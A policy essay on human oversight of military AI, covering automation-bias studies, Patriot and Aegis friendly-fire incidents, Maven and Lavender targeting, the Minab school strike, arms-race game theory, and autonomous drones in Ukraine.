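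Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. After advice from AI, the people who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing an answer, compared with 25 percent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

The differences are fairly small, and switching is not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a program that has passed its tests.

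Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often on advice from a well-tested source as on advice from one still in testing, while the public switched at similar rates for both.

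The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, but that figure is doubtful. The study had 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of these rounds, even those in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

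The result on automation bias is more solid and moderately encouraging. Cadets got 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. It is less clear whether West Point's training caused the difference, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also did just ten rounds in a survey that took about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake, so an officer in the tenth hour of a shift might do worse.

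### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence has the longest record of people supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper by Lauren Kahn and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems have a manual mode, a semi-automatic mode in which the crew approves each shot, and an automatic mode.

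In its 2002 guidance, the Army instructed Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, because ballistic missiles leave them so little time to respond. Crews trained largely through rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them little reason to doubt the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. A third friendly-fire incident began when a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site.

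Requiring a person's approval did not solve the problem. According to CSET, in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement. Breaking Defense reported that the F-18 shootdown came after the Army introduced measures to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

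The crews were also working under skies where almost everything was friendly, so even an error rate that looked tiny on a test range could be dangerous. In the first 30 days of the war, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have come from friendly aircraft.

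The Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact on an Aegis ship, even when the system could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. Yet this preference did not prevent the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988, in which the crew disregarded Aegis and nearly 300 people died.

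CSET concludes that an organisation can push its crews towards either kind of error. The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it covers only a handful of incidents 15 years apart and doesn't count the correct decisions that crews made under each approach.

Even an alert crew cannot prevent some failures, such as the Patriot accident described in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). The Patriot's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not hurry to install it because they assumed crews would restart the computer often enough. Ding attributes the resulting accident to the distance between the Army's users and its software contractors.

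### Faster plans

Much of the Pentagon's evidence for newer systems concerns speed. The Maven Smart System gathers images and other sensor data, highlights possible targets for analysts and passes strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and was considered the most efficient in American history.

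Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on Maven and observed one development exercise. These methods suited the study's purpose, which was to learn how the corps built the system, but they provide weak evidence about how often the system's targets were right. Army leaders hoped that units using Maven would eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, 20 people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision, and a single commander who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

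In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second, software matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as proposing infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

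The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reported that the software was as accurate as people and generated 30 times as many options. At equal accuracy, it also generates 30 times as many bad options, which someone has to find.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results of the third experiment, held in September 2025, for the Air Force. The best program's plans were workable 97 percent of the time. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable.

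| Task | People alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Battle planning (third DASH experiment) | 48% | 97% (best program) | Not published |

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. The developers of the best program had reorganised all the briefing data so that the program could use it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations.

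The bigger gap, in the last column of the table, is that the Air Force published no score for people and software planning together, even though the experiments were about human-machine teaming. If the software were that much better, the pooled experiments suggest that planners who edited its work would usually make it worse. But one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the programs' plans as "about 80% solutions", which suggests that people still had something to add. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), an Air Force scientist says a later experiment showed that a good team can free an operator's mental resources, but the account gives no performance figures either.

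### Fifteen wrong approvals

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

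The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, also think the claim about deciding in seconds was probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was setting that level before any officer looked at a name, because a lower level produces more targets and more mistakes.

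Brief reviews can catch many of a system's errors and still let many through. Suppose software recommends 300 targets a day, 10 percent of them wrong, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, or 100 minutes in total. A reviewer who catches half of the 30 wrong recommendations approves the other 15. If the reviewer also approves all 270 correct ones, about 5 percent of the approved targets are wrong. Over a 30-day month, the reviewer would approve 450 wrong targets, though some of those errors may harm nobody, for instance if a building is empty.

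The review has halved the number of errors, but extra speed can easily cancel that gain. If the staff uses the software to handle 900 recommendations a day, the same reviewer approves 45 wrong ones, more than the 30 that would have gone through at the old pace with no review.

More accurate software makes reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. But if the error rate falls to 1 percent and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches only one in ten, fewer than three wrong recommendations a day get through, far better than 15. In that case nearly all the safety comes from the software, and a government should not present the reviewer as the safeguard.

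A second reviewer who independently caught half of the remaining 15 errors would leave seven or eight. But if both reviewers look at the same outdated photograph, they will probably miss the same errors.

### The school in Minab

The United States relied on Maven in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) cites military figures showing that they had struck more than 13,000 by April 9. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but staffs can prepare targets before a war starts, so this rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each.

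Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools had turned hours or days of work into seconds. He did not name the tools. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he added, in a video quoted by DefenseScoop.

On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that more than 170 people died, most of them students. President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The Pentagon said the matter was still under investigation. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that nobody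 had confirmed whether AI played a part in the strike.

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people rather than AI for the school strike in Iran. The article explains how a review could have missed the error. Satellite images showed that the school had new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who had old information and did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

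A later account is more critical of the organisation. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about intelligence that needed rechecking, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, people overrode the software's alerts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

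Cooper's assurance could be true of Minab. A person may well have made the final decision to fire, but that person's approval was a weak safeguard if it relied on the same outdated data as the target list.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the idea to people who take the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong. By absorbing the blame, they protect the system and its makers.

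One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but according to CSET, a flurry of warnings made it very hard for them to recognise what was happening. CSET also reports that critics feared automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in emergencies.

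An officer with 20 seconds per target is in a similar position. If a strike kills a family, investigators will find that officer's name on the approval. They may find it harder to identify who set the confidence threshold, who let the data go out of date, or who decided that staff should approve 300 targets a day.

CSET notes that after crashes involving self-driving features, people often blame the software rather than the operator, and a commander could do the same to escape responsibility. Elish's idea also does not excuse an officer who had enough time and ignored a clear warning. In the Minab case, "human error" could describe an analyst who saw only an old image or a senior official who skipped a check, and the official would have had far more control over the outcome.

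A rule that makes a named officer answerable for each strike is fair only if the officer has enough information to know when to delay or refuse an attack, and can do so without being punished.

### Training, interface and tempo

Training works best if it teaches reviewers where the software fails and makes them practise on its mistakes. Patriot crews instead learned to react quickly and trust the system. A short introduction to AI may not be enough, since in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a modest background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. CSET recommends that organisations set qualification standards for users and consider retesting them after upgrades. Boeing added new flight software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

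The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in 90-day cycles, so its reviewers had to keep up with frequent changes. But this arrangement also let soldiers tell the developers when they noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it.

A good interface makes reviewers look at the evidence before they see the software's conclusion. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they received any advice, which may be one reason so few cadets followed bad advice. An analyst who opens an image with a red box already drawn around a building sees the software's conclusion first. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers.

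Designers also have to decide what the reviewer may override. Airbus builds its aircraft so that pilots cannot exceed certain limits, while Boeing's aircraft warn pilots but let them go past the limits. CSET finds that either approach can be safe if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. A firm limit seems better for preventing strikes based on old intelligence. The software could block a target until a named officer had checked recent images, whereas busy staff can dismiss an alert, as officials reportedly did before Minab. The military has to ask for such features early. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

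The time available for each review may matter most, because neither training nor a good display helps a reviewer who has no time to look. Reviewing 300 recommendations for five minutes each takes 25 hours, or five hours for a team of five. Whether five minutes is enough depends on the targets. A military can test this by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports test their screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

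Commanders could then limit approvals to a rate at which reviewers still catch an acceptable share of errors, and let the remaining recommendations wait. They will want to lift the limit when a battle is going badly. Someone other than the officer running the battle should have to agree to this and record the reason and the expected number of extra errors.

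## Restraint that depends on rivals

A military that slows its strikes so that people can check them cannot be sure that its enemies will do the same. Many pledges to hold back autonomous weapons therefore depend on what rivals do. American officials stated this condition only loosely in the 2010s. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used drones that selected their own targets in combat, and the Pentagon has begun to build a command for autonomous warfare.

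### Work's refusal and his worry

In 2016 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who promoted human-machine teaming, promised at a Washington Post event that "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." The NZ Herald reported that he allowed one exception, for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare".

This exception looks narrower than the one in his December 2015 speech, in which he would also have let machines fire to defend forces that were being attacked at machine speed. The two exceptions are consistent if "lethal authority" means authority to kill people, because a system such as Iron Dome shoots at rockets.

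Work worried that other countries would not make the same promise. He thought "authoritarian regimes" might prefer autonomous weapons because they leave the power to act with a handful of leaders. Soldiers, by contrast, can refuse orders or change sides.

Other American officials said that the country might have to follow if competitors built such weapons. That makes the refusal conditional, but it is unclear which competitors count, or whether they would have to test such weapons, field them or win battles with them. Work also said of new military capabilities, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This practice makes it hard for rivals to judge American restraint, because a Russian or Chinese planner who took him at his word would have to allow for autonomous weapons that the United States was hiding.

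### What speed and jamming justify

Militaries have a practical reason to let machines select targets when attacks arrive too fast for people to respond, or when an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator. These two situations justify different kinds of autonomy.

Speed is a strong argument for automating missile defence, as with the Phalanx gun, but a weak one for automating a drone that attacks trucks. Russia's V2U attack drone, which reportedly selects its own targets, flies at about 60 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*. At that speed it takes a minute to cover a kilometre, which is long enough for an operator to look at a picture and decide whether to strike.

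Commanders may also want to decide faster than the enemy across a whole battle. This version of the argument has no natural stopping point, because whenever one side drops a human check to save time, the other has a reason to drop one too.

Jamming is a better argument for autonomy in attack. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that cutting the link makes most of them useless. But the remedy depends on when the jamming occurs. If it blocks satellite navigation on the way to the target area, the drone can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. If the link fails after the operator has picked a target, the drone has to keep following that target, but it doesn't have to choose a target itself in either case.

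Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, can complete an attack after jamming cuts its link to the operator, according to Bondar in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). The operator marks a target, and the software follows whatever stands out and moves in the camera image, without distinguishing a tank from a bus. The first version reportedly cost about $300. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of the second version, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, which have similar abilities but cost about $50,000 each. A drone can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, but the cable adds weight and limits range.

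A drone has to select its own target only if it loses contact before anyone has found one, and usually only if the target moves. Staff can load the location of a fixed target, such as a bridge or a fuel depot, before launch.

| Function | Does speed justify it? | Does jamming justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down incoming missiles | Yes, when the crew has only seconds | Rarely, since crew and gun are usually close together |
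| Navigating without satellites | No | Yes |
| Following a target an operator selected | Sometimes, in the last seconds | Yes |
| Searching for and selecting targets | Rarely | Only for moving targets beyond the reach of a working link |

Drones also take a lot of people to operate. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a strike by one small drone. That is a good reason to let one person supervise several drones, but a much weaker reason to let drones operate with no supervision.

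### Two states and two choices

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to deploy drones that search for targets on their own or to hold them back. Each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each would most like to deploy while the other holds back, which gives it an advantage. It would rather both hold back than both deploy, because mutual deployment costs money and causes accidents without giving either an edge. Its worst outcome is to hold back while the other deploys. In each cell, A's score comes first.

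| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. Deploying is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both deploy and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back if the other side does is not credible here, because each state gains by breaking it.

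Now suppose inspectors have a 75 percent chance of catching a secret deployment before it gives any advantage. If they catch it, the other state also deploys, and both get 2. A state that cheats can then expect 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5, and the other state can expect 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1.75, 2.5 |
| **A deploys** | 2.5, 1.75 | 2, 2 |

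If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back too and 2.5 by deploying. If B deploys, A still does better by deploying, which gets it 2 instead of 1.75. Restraint can therefore last, but only if each state expects it of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A does better by holding back when 3*p* + 1.75(1 − *p*) is greater than 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above one third. Inspections also have to catch cheating more than half the time, because cheating is worth 4 − 2*q* when the chance of being caught is *q*, and this has to be less than the 3 A gets when both states hold back.

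The second game assumes that a state can respond quickly if its rival cheats. To do so, the state has to keep researching the weapon and perhaps keep some in storage, which the rival may mistake for preparation to cheat.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which a defence minister and a rival must choose at the same time between verifiable limits and rapid deployment. Real governments choose again every year and can respond to what the other did, which makes restraint easier to sustain than if they chose only once. Governments may also misjudge what each option is worth. If the drones often hit the wrong targets, a government could be better off holding back whatever its rival did.

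### Does restraint prevent an arms race?

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily and are "bound to foment an arms race". Drawing on the Cold War and on experience with remotely controlled drones, they expect crises to become less stable and wars more likely to escalate. When both sides in a crisis have weapons that can attack within seconds, each may fear losing its forces if it waits, and the machines may respond to a false alarm before anyone can stop them. Altmann and Sauer therefore see strategic as well as legal and ethical reasons for human control.

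Michael Horowitz studied the same risks before he oversaw the revision of Directive 3000.09. In *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he used military history to examine how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. He thought autonomy in conventional forces posed a potentially large risk to stability in a crisis. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that fighting at machine speed can help a country win faster but can also make it lose faster. A government that fears sudden defeat has more reason to strike first.

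Some of the worst cases involve nuclear weapons. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green describe an autonomous weapon that strikes a regional headquarters without anyone on the attacking side realising that the enemy also uses the site's communications to control nuclear forces. The enemy might read even a non-nuclear strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal.

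The prediction that the weapons would spread has held up well. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian uncrewed systems and found that, despite export controls, American companies had made 57 percent of the processors, most of them ordinary commercial products. There is less evidence about escalation. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a major war when they began using such drones, so their experience is weak evidence of how two states at peace would behave in a crisis.

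*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes the common objection that competition in AI is not a race, but suggests that it still works as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. The choice between "arms race" and "security dilemma" affects the remedy. States that want superiority are in the first game, where deploying alone is the best outcome. States that mainly fear being left behind may be closer to the second game, where better information about the rival can keep both from deploying.

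Talk of a race can also make a race more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about a race for human-level AI, argues that competition over autonomous weapons raises tension and reduces the chance of cooperation. In the second game, this would lower each state's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back, possibly below the one third needed for restraint.

These scholars disagree more about the remedy than about the danger. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer concludes that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits, so regulation is imperative. In a 2019 article comparing military AI with nuclear weapons, Matthijs Maas was hopeful that shared norms could slow the spread of military AI, but he expected accidents in complex military systems even where governments promised meaningful human control. If Maas is right, a pledge to keep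 people involved reduces the danger less than its supporters hope, and limits on how many such weapons a state deploys, and where, might reduce it more.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* about a test carried out two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. A Ukrainian unit sent ten small drones towards the front line. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. Nobody could watch the video or call the drones back. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

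Piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and the Ukrainians concluded that the ten drones had destroyed them. No recording of the attack exists. Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not there, and that Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. On an active front, something else might have killed the soldiers. But Kokhanovskyy, as a manufacturer, has little obvious reason to invent a test that broke with his own government's policy. His account is also much more direct than the UN panel's report on Libya, which did not confirm that any autonomous strike had killed anyone.

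The account of the test is also troubling for a reason unrelated to rivals. Using a drone that attacks everything it sees in an area is lawful only if everything there is a lawful target, and nobody could check that once the drones had left.

Ukraine did not repeat the attack on a larger scale. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the last stage of an attack and requires a person to identify and confirm the target. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control. But Kokhanovskyy said officials and defence companies were discussing whether to relax the rule, and by August Ukraine was testing software that selects targets by itself in Russian-occupied Crimea.

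### The V2U and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russian forces were using on the Sumy front in the north-east. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously. Its computer contained a Jetson Orin, a commercial module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and cameras. The drone could also navigate by comparing live video with stored photographs of the terrain.

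UNITED24 Media reported that an operator could at first take over the V2U through a Ukrainian mobile phone network. Bondar found that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems, while those intercepted in October and November had none. After that change, the operator had no apparent way to control the drone in flight, so there was no control signal for an enemy to jam.

Bondar's most alarming example needs more caution. In May 2025, a group of seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. She takes this as evidence that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group. But V2Us still had modems a month or two later, so an operator might have redirected at least one of the seven. The suggestion that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings is, as she acknowledges, inferred from pictures.

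The evidence is more detailed for the July 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which involved a Molniya rather than a V2U. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that about six drones flew together and none transmitted radio signals. Wreckage from these attacks contained cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. One computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

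That drone had apparently selected propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The victims may have died because the drone flew badly rather than because it chose its target badly, and an operator with a working link might have steered clear of the building or aborted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law handles such deaths badly because the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". This is a problem for drones that roam over a wide area, but less of one here, because people chose to send explosives to a petrol station in a city and can be held responsible for that choice.

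One state might also use such wreckage to check another's restraint. An operator cannot control a drone after launch if it has no antenna for receiving commands, and investigators may be able to tell from its code whether it was searching for targets or flying to one that people had selected. But they get this evidence only after an attack, the owner can encrypt the computer, and wreckage provides no evidence about drones still in storage. The public did not learn of the Bakhmut test for two years. Restraint in the second game requires a better than even chance of catching a cheat in time, and the experience in Ukraine does not suggest that governments have that chance.

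Robert Work expected authoritarian states to be more willing to delegate decisions to machines. Yet the first autonomous attack that anyone involved has publicly acknowledged came from Ukraine, a democracy, and Russia seems to have removed the V2U drone's modem because of jamming rather than distrust of its soldiers. The type of government may matter more to what a state does after its first attempt. Ukraine's ministry kept its prohibition after the test, while Russia, according to Bondar, continued to develop the V2U despite civilian casualties. The tests in Crimea suggest that this difference is shrinking.

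### What counts as full autonomy

In July, Bondar and Mande wrote that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but in the same paper they called the V2U fully autonomous. Three months earlier, Bondar had written that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

The statements mostly describe different things. "Edge" means that the computing happens on the weapon itself. Bondar and Mande use end-to-end autonomy to mean that a weapon receives a goal and works out the rest, including its route, target and method of attack. The V2U doesn't meet that definition if people still plan its mission and decide what its software learns to recognise. Directive 3000.09 requires much less of an autonomous weapon, only that it can select and engage targets by itself. BAKS, the German government's security policy academy, uses a similar test and counts even the old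 Patriot air-defence system as "fully autonomous".

The July paper is still somewhat inconsistent, because it calls a drone "fully autonomous" even though the drone does not meet the paper's own highest standard. But the dispute is mostly about the word "full", not what the V2U does. The sentence about end-to-end autonomy is not evidence that all sides are still holding back.

A pledge of restraint that depends on what rivals do needs to define autonomous weapons the same way for both sides. If the United States limits weapons that select and engage targets, it should ask whether rivals have fielded weapons that do the same. Bondar and Mande would widen the American definition to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. A rival could then meet the condition by fielding such software, even if it had no autonomous drones.

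### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme, which aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites this aim as an example of the pressure to compete. In late 2025 the Pentagon replaced Replicator with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started with $225 million. The administration requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027.

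Congress may not fund the full request. The administration put $53.6 billion for expanding drone production in a separate $350 billion package, which the Senate could pass by simple majority. House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. The Senate Appropriations Committee's ordinary defence bill would give the group an additional $3 billion, a large increase on its first budget but a small fraction of the request. Even the full $53.6 billion would be under 4 percent of the $1.45 trillion the administration wanted for defence, and much of it would buy aircraft and boats rather than software that selects targets.

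According to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, a four-star officer is to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September 2026, and each armed service will set up its own component. The United States already has 11 combatant commands, most recently adding Space Command in 2019. Hegseth justified the new command by saying that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures and that cheap, precise weapons had spread. "Today we need both quality and quantity," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

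In a November 30 memo that Vincent obtained, the officials preparing the command for its planned start in October 2027 told their staff to confer with Congress by the end of December about the command's powers to buy equipment. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary law. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

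Despite the command's name, its mission does not require weapons that select their own targets. It could buy thousands of Molniya-like drones that attack only what an operator has marked. It could also become the Pentagon's main buyer of weapons that need senior review, and press for quicker approval.

### Has the condition been met?

If the condition was a rival using weapons that select their own targets, Russia has probably met it. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, but several different signs support this conclusion. There is no comparable public evidence about China, the rival that matters most to American planners.

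A stricter condition would be that rivals gain an advantage the United States can match only by delegating too. The evidence does not yet support that. Meduza notes that machine vision is widely used only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. The V2U drone can't be jammed, so the best response is to shoot it down, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised guns that defend bases and vehicles against such attacks. American forces might still need drones that search alone, for example to hunt missile launchers far behind jammed front lines. But that need comes from the jamming and would exist even if Russia and China kept people in control of every strike.

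There is also no public evidence that American restraint has ended. The Pentagon has not published its overdue revision of the directive or confirmed any lethal autonomous weapon. The budget request and the new command show that it wants many more uncrewed weapons quickly. Hegseth justified the command by cost and the pace of war, not by Russia delegating decisions to machines. If the Pentagon relaxes its rules for those reasons, it will have abandoned restraint on grounds other than the condition officials once set.

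Bondar and Mande think waiting is a mistake because Russia learns from every engagement. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and recommend starting with experiments in exercises and places that the United States controls. The Pentagon can do that without giving up restraint in war, because the directive does not count tests, exercises and experiments as fielding.

A government that wants to keep a conditional pledge credible could publish the conditions that would release it from the pledge. It could say that it will not field drones that search for people unless a named rival has done so repeatedly and the government's own tests show that neither defences nor weapons whose targets an operator selects are an adequate response. It could then limit the exception to the mission that needs it, such as attacks on military vehicles in a jammed area without civilians. Without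 such limits, a government could cite six plywood drones over Zaporizhzhia to justify using a swarm of any size, anywhere.

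## National restraint and international rules

A government that will hold back on autonomous weapons only while its rivals do has good reason to want rules that bind them too. States have discussed such rules in Geneva since 2014, and several of them have adopted voluntary policies on autonomous weapons during the same period. Those policies could make a treaty easier to reach by giving governments common standards, or they could give governments a reason to refuse one. The 2026 Geneva talks are the best test so far of which effect the policies have.

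### The Political Declaration and REAIM

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its practices are non-binding, and Breaking Defense (2023) described them as based on Pentagon policies. The original had 12 points and called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Gizmodo's *First-Ever International Killer Robots Summit Was a Human Rights Flop*. A revised version with ten measures followed in November. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, to train users, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States noted in a 2024 paper for the CCW that the measures apply to every military use of AI, whereas Directive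 3000.09 covers only weapon systems.

The November version is also weaker. It calls for "appropriate care" but omits the phrase about human judgment, and it drops an earlier commitment to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody checks whether endorsing countries comply. By late November 2024 the State Department listed 58, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan but not China or Russia.

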